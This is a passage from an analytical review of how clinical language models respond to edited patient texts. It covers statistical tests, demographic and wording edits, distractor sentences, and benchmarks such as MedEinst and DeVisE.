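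Two other scores summarise how well the answers to the two texts agree over a whole dataset. Let p₁₁ be the share of pairs with "yes" both times, p₁₀ the share with "yes" and then "no", and so on. Let a₁ and a₀ be the overall shares of "yes" and "no" on the originals, and b₁ and b₀ the shares on the edited texts. The *phi coefficient* and the *mutual information* are

φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

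MI = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ ln[pᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ)].

A higher value of either measure means the answers to the two texts are more closely linked. Phi can also be negative, if the edit tends to reverse answers. Both measures work badly when almost every answer is the same. If all the edited texts get a "yes", for example, b₀ is zero and phi is undefined.

Calculating the divergences and log-odds requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Companies with closed models often don't provide these, and the probability of a single token means little when the answer is a paragraph of advice. For short answers, a tester can run each text many times and use the share of "yes" answers to estimate the probability of "yes". Ten runs are too few to detect the shift in the example for a single patient, because an estimate near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

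### Testing whether the difference is chance

For KL divergence and JSD, every case has two values, one for the edit and one for its matched paraphrase. Yang and colleagues subtract the second from the first to get a difference Dᵢ, and apply a *paired t-test*:

t = D̄ / (s / √N),

where D̄ is the average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because some cases are close calls in which any rewording can move the answer. Subtracting within a case removes much of that variation. The test is one-sided, which means that it looks only for edits with a larger effect than the paraphrase.

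A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the team uses a *bootstrap* to compare the flip rates of the gender swap and the paraphrase. They draw 919 questions at random from the 919 MedQA questions, with repeats allowed, calculate both flip rates on that draw, and repeat this 10,000 times. In the smaller model, the flip rate for the gender swap was no higher than for the paraphrase in 27.2% of the draws, so the p-value is 0.272. The JSD gave nearly the same result (p = 0.285).

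The p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the difference between the two flip rates, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. The result therefore does not rule out an effect of gender, which could be responsible for as many as three extra changed answers per 100 questions.

In the larger model, the p-values were 0.038 for the flip rate and 0.016 for the JSD. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the experiment included four tests, one per score on each of two models. With four independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to the triage benchmark, where 12 tests per score and model gave a threshold of about 0.004. For the four MedQA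 tests, the threshold would be 0.0125, and both p-values are above that. The correction is strict here because the flip rate and the JSD measure much the same thing, so the result is best read as a hint of a gender effect.

All these tests compare how much the model's output changes. An edit can cause no more changes than a paraphrase and still be harmful if its changes mostly go one way. Suppose that changing the patient from a man to a woman changes 20 triage decisions, and a paraphrase also changes 20. If the paraphrase makes 10 decisions more urgent and 10 less urgent, while the gender swap makes 4 more urgent and 16 less urgent, the flip rates are equal but women are at a disadvantage.

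*McNemar's test*, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, can detect this. It uses only the pairs whose answer changed and tests whether changes in the two directions are equally common, as they should be if the edit has no effect. A split of 16 to 4 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.012. The test works even with a single run on each text, but it misses effects that cancel out, such as when a model under-triages women with chest pain and over-triages women with headaches.

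### Trying the method on known effects

Yang and colleagues tested their comparison on an effect that had to be present. They swapped the gender in 100 triage cases and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline. The 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer in 96% of cases and never did so for the paraphrases. All five scores (flip rate, KL divergence, JSD, phi and mutual information) detected the effect. This shows that the method can detect a strong effect, but a bias in triage would be far weaker.

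As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. None of the five scores showed an effect in the larger model. In the smaller one, only KL divergence did, with a p-value of 0.046, just below the threshold. One such result among five uncorrected tests is not surprising even if the edit has no effect.

The team simulated edits and paraphrases to find out how weak an effect the scores can detect. They added random shifts of a known size to the log-odds that the two Llama models had given on the real triage cases, with larger shifts for the edits than for the paraphrases. On the question of whether the patient needed a visit, KL divergence and JSD detected moderate effects almost every time, while the other three scores detected them little more often than the 5% expected by chance. With some background noise but no effect, false positives averaged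 4.3%, close to the intended 5%.

The simulation probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. It computed KL divergence and JSD from the exact probabilities but the flip rate from one random answer per text, whereas the real triage experiment used the majority of three answers. The simulated shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so the simulation doesn't cover a bias that is always in the same direction.

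Yang and colleagues tested for that kind of bias using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. Because people associate men with higher-status jobs, including in what they write, the researchers expected that changing a biography's subject from a man to a woman would make the models less likely to answer "professor".

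The signed coefficient was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but the models' probabilities were rarely near 50%. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit almost never changed the answer. In the larger model, the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 31 biographies.

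On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect in the smaller model (p = 0.093), but the signed coefficient was still highly significant. The signed coefficient can therefore detect a small, consistent bias that a count of changed answers would miss. Whether such a bias matters in a clinic depends on how many cases are close calls and whether staff see the model's probabilities or only its answer.

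The biography set is also about 45 times the size of the triage set. A t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the published p-values give a rough idea of what would happen with only 100 biographies. The signed regression would probably still detect the bias, with a t-statistic of about 3. The JSD comparison would have a p-value of around 0.12 in the larger model and would usually fail to detect the bias. A null result from 100 clinical cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bias of this size, even with one of the more sensitive scores.

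A further experiment shows why the choice between signed and unsigned tests matters. Yang and colleagues gave the two Llama models 70 non-clinical decisions from DiscrimEval, such as whether to approve a request, and varied the person's age, race or gender. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, twice the shift in the biographies. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than its matched paraphrase on any of the five scores. The researchers did not use the signed regression because every comparison started from the same reference person, a white 60-year-old man. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered them in others, a consistent rise of 1.00 could be a real effect of race that the unsigned scores cannot separate from the noise.

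## Edits that should leave the answer unchanged

Researchers have tried many edits to clinical text that should leave the answer unchanged, from swapping the patient's gender to inserting stray spaces, and the models' answers often changed. But most of these studies had no matched paraphrase baseline, so it is often unclear whether a model reacted to the gender, tone or race that an edit was meant to vary, or would have reacted to any change of wording.

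### Gender and tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited questions like those patients send to a clinic or post online. Some were Reddit posts, and the rest came from OncQA, a set of cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a message from the patient. The researchers left out cases where gender matters, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

The researchers made nine kinds of edit. For four of them, Llama-3-8B swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the message sound unsure ("maybe", "I think") or made it more expressive ("wow", "really"). Simple text rules made the other five, which included typing errors and extra spaces. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then each answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised a visit, and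 whether it advised a test, referral or other resource.

To allow for sampling noise, the researchers subtracted the rate at which answers changed when the original message was repeated. The table shows the remaining rate in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
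| Unsure language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

All of these figures are statistically significant except the one for extra spaces in the last column. The paper concludes that the models let non-clinical information influence their clinical decisions, which is broadly true, but the table doesn't show a special role for gender. Swapping the patient's gender changed 7.8% of the home-care answers beyond the sampling noise, and typing errors changed 7.0%, each with an error margin of about three points. The nine edits serve as rough controls for one another, and only expressive language clearly stands out. It also lengthened the messages the most,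 by about 15% in the cancer cases. The paper attributes the disparities to overall brittleness rather than to consistent or directional effects of particular edits.

Its most worrying figures concern advice that wrongly reduces care. The models told patients to manage at home against the clinicians' judgement more often than resampling alone would explain, by 5.9 points after the expressive edit and 5.1 points after the gender swap. But overall accuracy did not change, so the models must have made fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as calling in patients who could have stayed at home. Missed care may well be the more dangerous mistake, but these figures don't show that the edits made the advice worse overall.

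The paper also reports that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. This compares different patients, whose messages may differ in many ways besides gender, so it is weaker evidence of bias than changing only the gender in each message would be.

### The comparison with medical students

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also react to such edits. They took 50 cancer cases and 50 Reddit posts and made four edited versions of each: gender swapped, gender removed, unsure and expressive. The readers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three of them answered the three triage questions for every version, and nobody saw two versions of the same case.

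The paper concludes that gender and tone influence language models more than they influence people. It found higher mutual information between answers to the original and edited texts for the students than for the models, and interprets this as a sign that the students' answers were more stable. But mutual information is a poor measure of stability when almost every answer is the same. The students gave a mixture of answers, while the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral.

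Mutual information can be lower for a model that never changes its answers than for people who often do. Suppose a model recommends a test in 99 of 100 cases and gives the same answers after an edit. Its mutual information is 0.056 nats. If a group of students recommends a test in half the cases and changes a quarter of its answers after the edit, equally often in each direction, its mutual information is 0.13 nats. The paper chose mutual information because the models' answers were so lopsided, but flip rates would have been easier to interpret. The claim that people are steadier than models remains unproven.

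### The same edits against a matched paraphrase

Yang and colleagues reran the test on the same 100 cases using Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, with a matched paraphrase for every edit. Four edits, three questions, five scores and two models made 120 tests. Five were significant after correction, all for expressive language on the 8B model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant.

The expressive edit changed the smaller model's home-care answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, and the larger model's only two points more often. Compared with the simpler control, which added a sentence about a family member, the differences were 26 and 10 points. Much of the apparent effect of tone therefore came from how heavily the edit rewrote the message. The gender edits, which usually alter only a few words, did not change significantly more answers than even the simpler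 control did.

The reanalysis removes the main support for the claim that these models are especially sensitive to gender, but it does not show that their advice is reliable. Patients can reasonably complain if rewording a sentence changes the advice they get, whether or not the rewording involves gender. The effect of expressive language on the 8B model also remained after the reanalysis. Some of the paraphrases for that edit changed too little, but half of them reached at least 97% of their target.

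The tests could also have missed a modest gender effect. If a gender swap and its paraphrase each changed 10% of the answers, independently of each other, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The gender swap's rate would then have to be about 11 points higher than the paraphrase's to be significant at the corrected threshold. The scores based on probabilities are more sensitive, but Yang and colleagues did not report a signed test for these cases, which could have shown whether changing the patient from a man to a woman consistently made the advice less urgent.

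The reanalysis did not include GPT-4, Palmyra-Med or the medical students, so those parts of the original work remain untested. Its larger model also differed slightly from the original 70B model, which is listed as Llama 3.3 in the code settings published with *The MedPerturb Dataset*. As of August 2026, the dataset's project page contained no response to the reanalysis.

### Race and other patient labels

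Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, a test of bias in pain treatment that Logé and colleagues published in 2021. It has 50 short cases with blanks for the patient's race, gender and name. The tester asks a model whether to give pain relief, then compares its probability of refusing across eight groups, in 28 pairwise comparisons. Logé and colleagues found seven significant differences in GPT-2 Large, mostly to the disadvantage of Asian men.

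The repeat found five group differences, and Asian men again did worst. The largest gap was 2.9 percentage points, between Asian and Hispanic men. But paraphrasing the cases without changing the patient's group also shifted GPT-2's probability of refusing, and the shift was significant in 18 of 28 tests. The corresponding paraphrase also had a significant effect for four of the five group differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording.

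That inference is weaker than it looks, because both effects can be real. The relevant test is whether changing the race had a different effect from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues compared the two directly with a regression, but only for Black and white men and for Asian and white men. None of the five significant differences was between either of those pairs. For Asian and white men, the GPT-2 result depended on the control. The model showed a significant disadvantage against an added neutral sentence (p < 0.001) but not against the paraphrase (p = 0.43). The Q-Pain result for GPT-2 therefore seems unresolved.

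The GPT-2 result also matters little for current practice, since GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. Two Qwen3 models showed no significant racial bias in the same regression. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2024 study of eight newer models also found no significant overall bias on Q-Pain. With only 50 cases, though, a small bias could easily go undetected.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, and it found differences that are harder to dismiss. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases that did not mention the patient's race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. They then made 23 copies of each case and gave each copy a different label, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine other models answered four questions about every copy: how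 urgent the case was, what tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

The version published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 was larger still, with 1,000 cases in 32 variations and more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real.

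The control in the 2024 version is the same case without a label, so it can't rule out that adding words, whatever they say, changed the answers. How much this matters depends on the question. For urgency, the models' combined score rose by only 0.015 to 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the labels with a significant increase, which included "Black" and "unhoused", and an irrelevant added phrase could plausibly have the same effect. Looking at the models separately doesn't help, because 23 labels and nine models make 207 comparisons. At the 5% threshold, about ten of those could be significant by chance, and the preprint names three significant results.

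The effects on recommendations for mental health assessments are far larger. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for patients labelled as unhoused than for the unlabelled control, and Qwen-2-72B was 36.4% more likely to recommend one for patients labelled as bisexual. The paraphrases that Yang and colleagues tested on MedQA changed about 14% of the smaller model's answers, so rewording is a poor explanation for effects this large. The published study reports that the models recommended assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The expected answer for an unhoused patient is debatable because their living conditions might be a reason for an assessment, but it is much harder to justify an assessment for a bisexual patient with a sprained ankle.

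The income labels can also serve as controls for each other. Across the models, "high-income" made advanced tests significantly more likely and "low-income" made them less likely. Because the labels differ by only one word, a general reaction to added text is unlikely to explain these opposite effects. A matched paraphrase would strengthen the evidence, but this pattern is already good reason to think the models responded to the patient's income.

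Newer models are not necessarily better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. Labels may also interact. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), a study of emergency triage, found that differences between the sexes were most pronounced in certain racial groups, so a test that averages over race could miss them.

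### Typing errors, abbreviations and drug names

A misspelled word usually leaves the clinical content intact. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of typing errors ("diabtes"), homophones ("heel" for "heal") and missing words on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small model trained on medical text. The three tasks were to judge the sentiment of a tweet, classify a medical abstract by disease, and answer a question about a medical note. In the heaviest edits, typing errors affected up to half of the characters.

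In the paper's main result, performance was stable or better, meaning it improved or fell by less than 5%, in 151 of 270 cases (56%). Those cases come from only 72 experiments, most of them counted four times because the team scored them in four ways. Without the tweets, performance was stable or better in 108 of 162 cases (67%), and only 3 of the 15 worst failures remain. For typing errors and homophones, performance was stable or better in 32 of 48 experiments, and none lost more than half of the original performance.

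Replacing a word with a homophone can make a note harder to understand. For example, replacing "disease" with "decease" produces a real word with a different meaning, so a reader has to guess from the context that it is a mistake. This makes it a harder test than a misspelling like "diabtes".

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, tested abbreviations and changes of style on 512 MedQA cases. They removed the multiple-choice options, so nine open-weight models had to name the diagnosis themselves. A program replaced words with abbreviations from a list based on clinical notes, such as "dx" for "diagnosis". Accuracy fell most in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, by 3.9 percentage points, and did not fall in DeepSeek-R1.

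Real abbreviations might lower accuracy even less, since some of the loss may come from abbreviations that few clinicians would write. The program turned "Two weeks" into "ll wks" and "temperature" into "tm", although "tm" stands for "temperature" in only about 3% of its uses in the clinical notes used to build the list.

For the change of style, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each case in casual speech, with fillers such as "uh" and "you know". Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. One clinician checked 51 of the rewrites and judged them all equivalent to the originals. But in the published example, "Creatinine 4.2 mg/dL" became "creatinine quite high at 4.2", which adds an interpretation of the number. Such hints could hide some of the accuracy lost to the change of style.

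Abbreviations significantly reduced accuracy in four of the nine models at the 5% threshold, and the casual style did so in the same four. However, the study ran 27 such tests, and none of these eight results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The safest reading is that these edits reduce accuracy only slightly, and least in the strongest models.

In the diagnosis test in *The Medium is the Message*, which used 1,333 cases, mostly from MedQA, extra spaces lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. That is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' finding that adding blank space equal to ten sentences hardly changed accuracy in either of the two models they tested. The placement of the spaces may explain the difference, since Cai and colleagues put them only between sentences. But all seven edits in the earlier study lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 5.2 points for exclamation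 marks to 8.7 for extra spaces. This suggests that something common to all the edited copies lowered accuracy, which a comparison with reworded copies might have revealed.

Swapping a drug's brand and generic names should leave the answer unchanged, since both refer to the same drug, but one name can help a model more than the other. "Metoprolol" ends in "-olol", like many other beta blockers, while its brand name, Lopressor, has no such clue. Cai and colleagues report that Gallifant and colleagues (2024) found lower accuracy on MedQA and another set of medical questions after swapping drug names. A model that does worse with the brand name may have learned little about the drug. It may also have seen the original question in training, a possibility that Cai and colleagues raise for any model whose accuracy drops after an edit.

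### Edits that take information away

Removing words can change the correct answer, so a drop in accuracy is not necessarily the model's fault. Joshi and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the words, choosing among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In one of their examples, "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, became "scleral". Performance was stable in only 8 of 24 experiments. It fell by more than half in four experiments, all of which involved missing words.

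They describe this as a weakness that developers should fix. But no model can recover a finding that has been removed from the text, and the best response may be to say that information is missing. To test whether a model relies on surface cues, the tester would have to remove only words that don't bear on the answer.

Sometimes removing a word even helped. In one example, the dataset labels an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease. The model classified it as a tumour until the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma". "Tumour" was a sensible answer, so the improvement probably has more to do with the label than with the model.

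Summaries can also lose information. In another part of *The MedPerturb Dataset*, GPT-4 turned 100 exam and dermatology cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's replies. The simulated patient answered only what the doctor asked, so the summary could not include findings that never came up. The medical students recommended home management over 30% more often with the summaries than with the original cases, and recommended about 20% fewer tests and referrals. The models' overall recommendations hardly changed.

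The paper warns that summaries written by language models could affect clinicians' decisions, and suggests two explanations for why the summaries changed the students' answers more than the models'. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, or models may be better than people at reading text written by models. If the first explanation is correct, the students were right to change their answers, and the models' stability is not a strength. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody established the correct answer for each summary.

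### Edits that add a distraction

An added sentence leaves all the original information in place, but the model has to recognise that the addition is irrelevant. Cai and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten everyday details for each case, such as a hobby or a planned trip, and inserted them between the original sentences. This reduced accuracy more than abbreviations or a casual style did. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. Three of the nine results, all three for small or older models, would remain statistically significant after a correction for 27 tests.

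Two of the models went through further versions of the test. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Added to the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Five, scattered | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| Ten, scattered | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| Ten, in one block | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Blank space in place of the ten | 39.0 | 39.9 |

Adding five sentences caused nearly all of the decline in performance, and scattering them was worse than keeping them together. Cai and colleagues conclude from the last row that the sentences' content caused the decline, rather than the added length. The blank space in that row is an imperfect control, because models often process a long run of spaces as just a few tokens. Still, a mistake by Llama 3.1 8B fits their conclusion. The patient had kidney failure after a heart procedure, caused by cholesterol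 that had broken loose and blocked small vessels. One added sentence said that he had recently renovated his kitchen and chosen granite countertops. The model attributed his illness to silica from the granite and diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, an autoimmune disease.

This was a bad answer, but the detail was not completely irrelevant. Researchers have linked breathing silica dust to scleroderma, so a doctor might briefly consider silica exposure before noting that choosing a countertop doesn't involve cutting one. A clinician had reviewed the added sentences for only 51 of the 512 cases. To test whether a model ignores irrelevant text, testers should use details with no medical associations and test plausible distractions like this one separately.

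Stronger models were better at ignoring the added details. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 1.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1, but neither drop was significant. In the kitchen case, gpt-oss-120b considered the countertops in its reasoning and dismissed them. Both models and GPT-5 were released in 2025, and none of the studies described here tested a model released in 2026. The high error rates of the smallest models are therefore a poor basis for predicting how current models would perform.

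A false medical detail is much harder for a model to ignore. When Omar and colleagues inserted one fabricated detail into standard cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the rate to 7.67%. Unlike a planned trip, a made-up finding looks like evidence, and a model might be right to use it if there is no reason to doubt the record. The figures are better read as a measure of how readily a model accepts false input than of how much it relies on surface cues.

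## Edits that should change the answer

When an edit replaces the beer drinker's denial of drug use with cocaine use, the correct answer changes from "none" to "current". Most edits to a patient's condition have less clear-cut effects on the answer. If a tester raises a heart rate from 89 to 120 and asks whether the patient will die in hospital, the edited patient has no recorded outcome to check against. The predicted risk should go up, but there is no correct figure for it, and the yes-or-no answer may reasonably stay the same.

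### Scoring a change of known direction

*DeVisE*, the set of edited intensive-care notes, has two scores for cases where only the direction is known. Both start from a grade for each vital sign, from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high). A heart rate of 51 to 90 is normal, for example, and anything above 110 is very high. The severity shift of an edit is

Δs = |grade after the edit| − |grade before the edit|.

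Raising the heart rate from 89 to 120 gives a shift of 2, and lowering it from 120 to 89 gives −2. The *direction score* is the share of edits that move the predicted risk in the right direction, up for a positive shift and down for a negative one. A model whose predictions moved at random would score about 50%.

The *monotonicity score* checks whether larger shifts have larger effects on average. Let m(k) be the average change in predicted risk over all edits with shift k. The model should satisfy

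m(−2) ≤ m(−1) ≤ m(0) ≤ m(1) ≤ m(2),

with m below zero for negative shifts and above zero for positive ones. That makes eight conditions (four comparisons and four signs). The published scores are all multiples of 12.5%, so they appear to be the share of these eight that a model met.

This test is fairly easy to pass when results are averaged. Suppose a worse vital sign raises the predicted risk by one percentage point in 60 patients and lowers it by one point in 40. The average change is positive, as it should be, but the model reacted the wrong way in 40 patients, so its direction score is 60%. A model can also do well on both scores and still predict badly, because neither uses the patients' actual outcomes.

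### An early test on trial reports

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition that tested how systems responded to edited statements whose correct answers were known. Each system read part of a report on a breast cancer trial, along with a statement about the trial, and decided whether the report supported or contradicted the statement. The organisers used ChatGPT to edit the statements and corrected the results by hand. For example, if the original statement was "treatment lasts 14 days", an answer-preserving edit might change "14 days" to "two weeks", and an answer-changing edit might change it to "a year". The test set had 500 original statements and 5,000 edited ones.

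Jullien and colleagues scored the two kinds of edit separately. *Faithfulness* is the share of answer-changing edits after which the system changed its answer, counting only cases where it had judged the original correctly. *Consistency* is the share of answer-preserving edits after which the system kept its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Across 25 systems, faithfulness averaged 0.72 and consistency 0.67. Systems with similar accuracy on the original statements sometimes differed in faithfulness. Two systems built on GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight here) of 0.77 on those statements, and five built on DeBERTa, a much smaller model, averaged 0.76. Average faithfulness was 0.91 for the GPT-4 systems and 0.76 for the DeBERTa systems. One system based on BART, another small model, had an F1 score of 0.66 but a faithfulness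 of only 0.03.

A system can score high on faithfulness in this test without understanding the edits. Of the 1,776 answer-changing edits, 1,500 were reworded contradictions, for which the correct answer was always "contradiction". A system that treated any unfamiliar wording as a sign of contradiction would therefore score well on faithfulness but lose points on consistency. A similar shortcut may have affected some entries. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) analysed their own system's errors and found that it relied on simple shortcuts, especially when an edit had kept the meaning.

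### Replacing the clue that decides a diagnosis

The trial statements could be checked against a report. Diagnosis is harder, because the model has to weigh clues that point to different diseases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *MedEinst* to test whether models change their diagnosis when the most important clue changes. The name comes from the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when a problem calls for a different one. The dataset has 5,383 edited pairs covering 49 diseases, which the team built in four stages:

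1. **Filtering.** They started from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients with a probability for each possible disease. They kept cases where the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5% in probability.
2. **Narration.** A language model turned each patient's list of features into a first-person account, which became the *control* case.
3. **Rewriting.** A language model found the features that favoured the correct diagnosis over the rival and replaced them with features of the rival from the DDXPlus knowledge base. The result is the *trap* case, whose correct diagnosis is the rival.
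4. **Verification.** GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair. It stayed in the dataset if at least two of them agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heart rate and low oxygen. In the control case, he has a history of spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and that is the correct diagnosis. The trap case replaces this history with one of deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs, so the intended diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. Both versions include a family history of pneumothorax. The model in this example answered "pneumothorax" both times.

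The main score is the *Bias Trap Rate*. Among the pairs whose control case the model diagnosed correctly, it is the share whose trap case got the same diagnosis as the control:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs with the control diagnosis on both cases) / (pairs with the control case right).

The table gives the results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a model that got a control case right also got the paired trap case right.

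| Model | Control right | Both right | Bias Trap Rate | Trap right, given control right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 39.7 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 25.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.1 | 11.1 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 11.4 | 43.3 | 28.1 |
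| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 6.5 | 1.2 | 44.0 | 18.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9 | 11.7 | 53.9 | 28.5 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7 | 6.2 | 54.2 | 22.3 |
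| MDAgent (Qwen3-32B) | 29.7 | 10.3 | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| DyLAN (Qwen3-32B) | 32.1 | 8.1 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| ECR-Agent (Qwen3-32B) | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 | 34.8 |

A low Bias Trap Rate can be misleading. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of any single model, but it got both cases right in only 3.2% of pairs. It often avoided the trap by giving a third diagnosis that was also wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that larger models have stronger expectations, which make it harder for them to take in contrary evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this account, since both did well on the control cases and fell for many traps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit it, and among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest fell for traps at the highest rate. Each model's rate also covers a different set of pairs, because it depends on which control cases the model got right. A fairer comparison would use only the pairs whose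 control case every model diagnosed correctly.

It is also unclear how many of the traps have one clearly correct diagnosis. In the example, a doctor would want to rule out an embolism quickly, but a 22-year-old smoker with this pain and a family history of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) could still have one. The control cases have the same problem, because the filter selected patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely in the dataset. This may be one reason no model without extra training got more than 54.3% of the control cases right.

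Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs by answering seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate. The team reports that 96.1% of pairs were valid, meaning that they passed all seven. That figure can't be right as stated, because only 94.3% passed one of the questions. The difference is small, and a few per cent of bad pairs could not produce trap rates above 40%. But the physicians were approving diagnoses, which is easier than reaching them independently. The results are good evidence that models often keep a diagnosis after its main support is gone, but it is unknown how often a careful doctor would do the same.

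### A remedy and where its gains came from

ECR-Agent, in the last row of the table, is the team's proposed remedy. It runs on Qwen3-32B, which lists up to five possible diagnoses and, separately, the facts of the case. It then searches medical databases for evidence that would distinguish the candidates and links this evidence to the patient's facts in a graph. A candidate loses points if the facts contradict it or if expected evidence is missing. The model makes the final diagnosis from the graph, its first impression and similar past cases.

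Those past cases came from a training stage with 853 DDXPlus patients. Whenever the agent got a diagnosis wrong, GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds of feedback, and the agent stored the reasoning that led to the correct diagnosis.

Compared with Qwen3-32B alone, the agent lowered the Bias Trap Rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and doubled the share of pairs with both cases right, from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of that gain came from the control cases, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.5%. In pairs where the control case was right, the share with the trap case also right rose only from 29.5% to 34.8%, and the agent reached 35.9% without its training stage. The stored cases therefore seem to have improved the agent's diagnoses of DDXPlus patients without making it more responsive to a changed clue. None of the other systems had this training, and the team did not test the agent on patients from another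 source.

### Changing one vital sign in an intensive-care note

*DeVisE* applies the direction and monotonicity scores to 1,001 notes on real patients, taken from MIMIC discharge summaries and cut down to what the doctors knew on admission. Each note also has a template version that lists only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. Of the 166,731 edits, 141,706 change a vital sign and the rest change a demographic fact. Eight models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. The table shows the effect of the vital-sign edits on the mortality predictions, in per cent.

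| Model | Flips, raw notes | Flips, templates | Right direction, raw notes | Right direction, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
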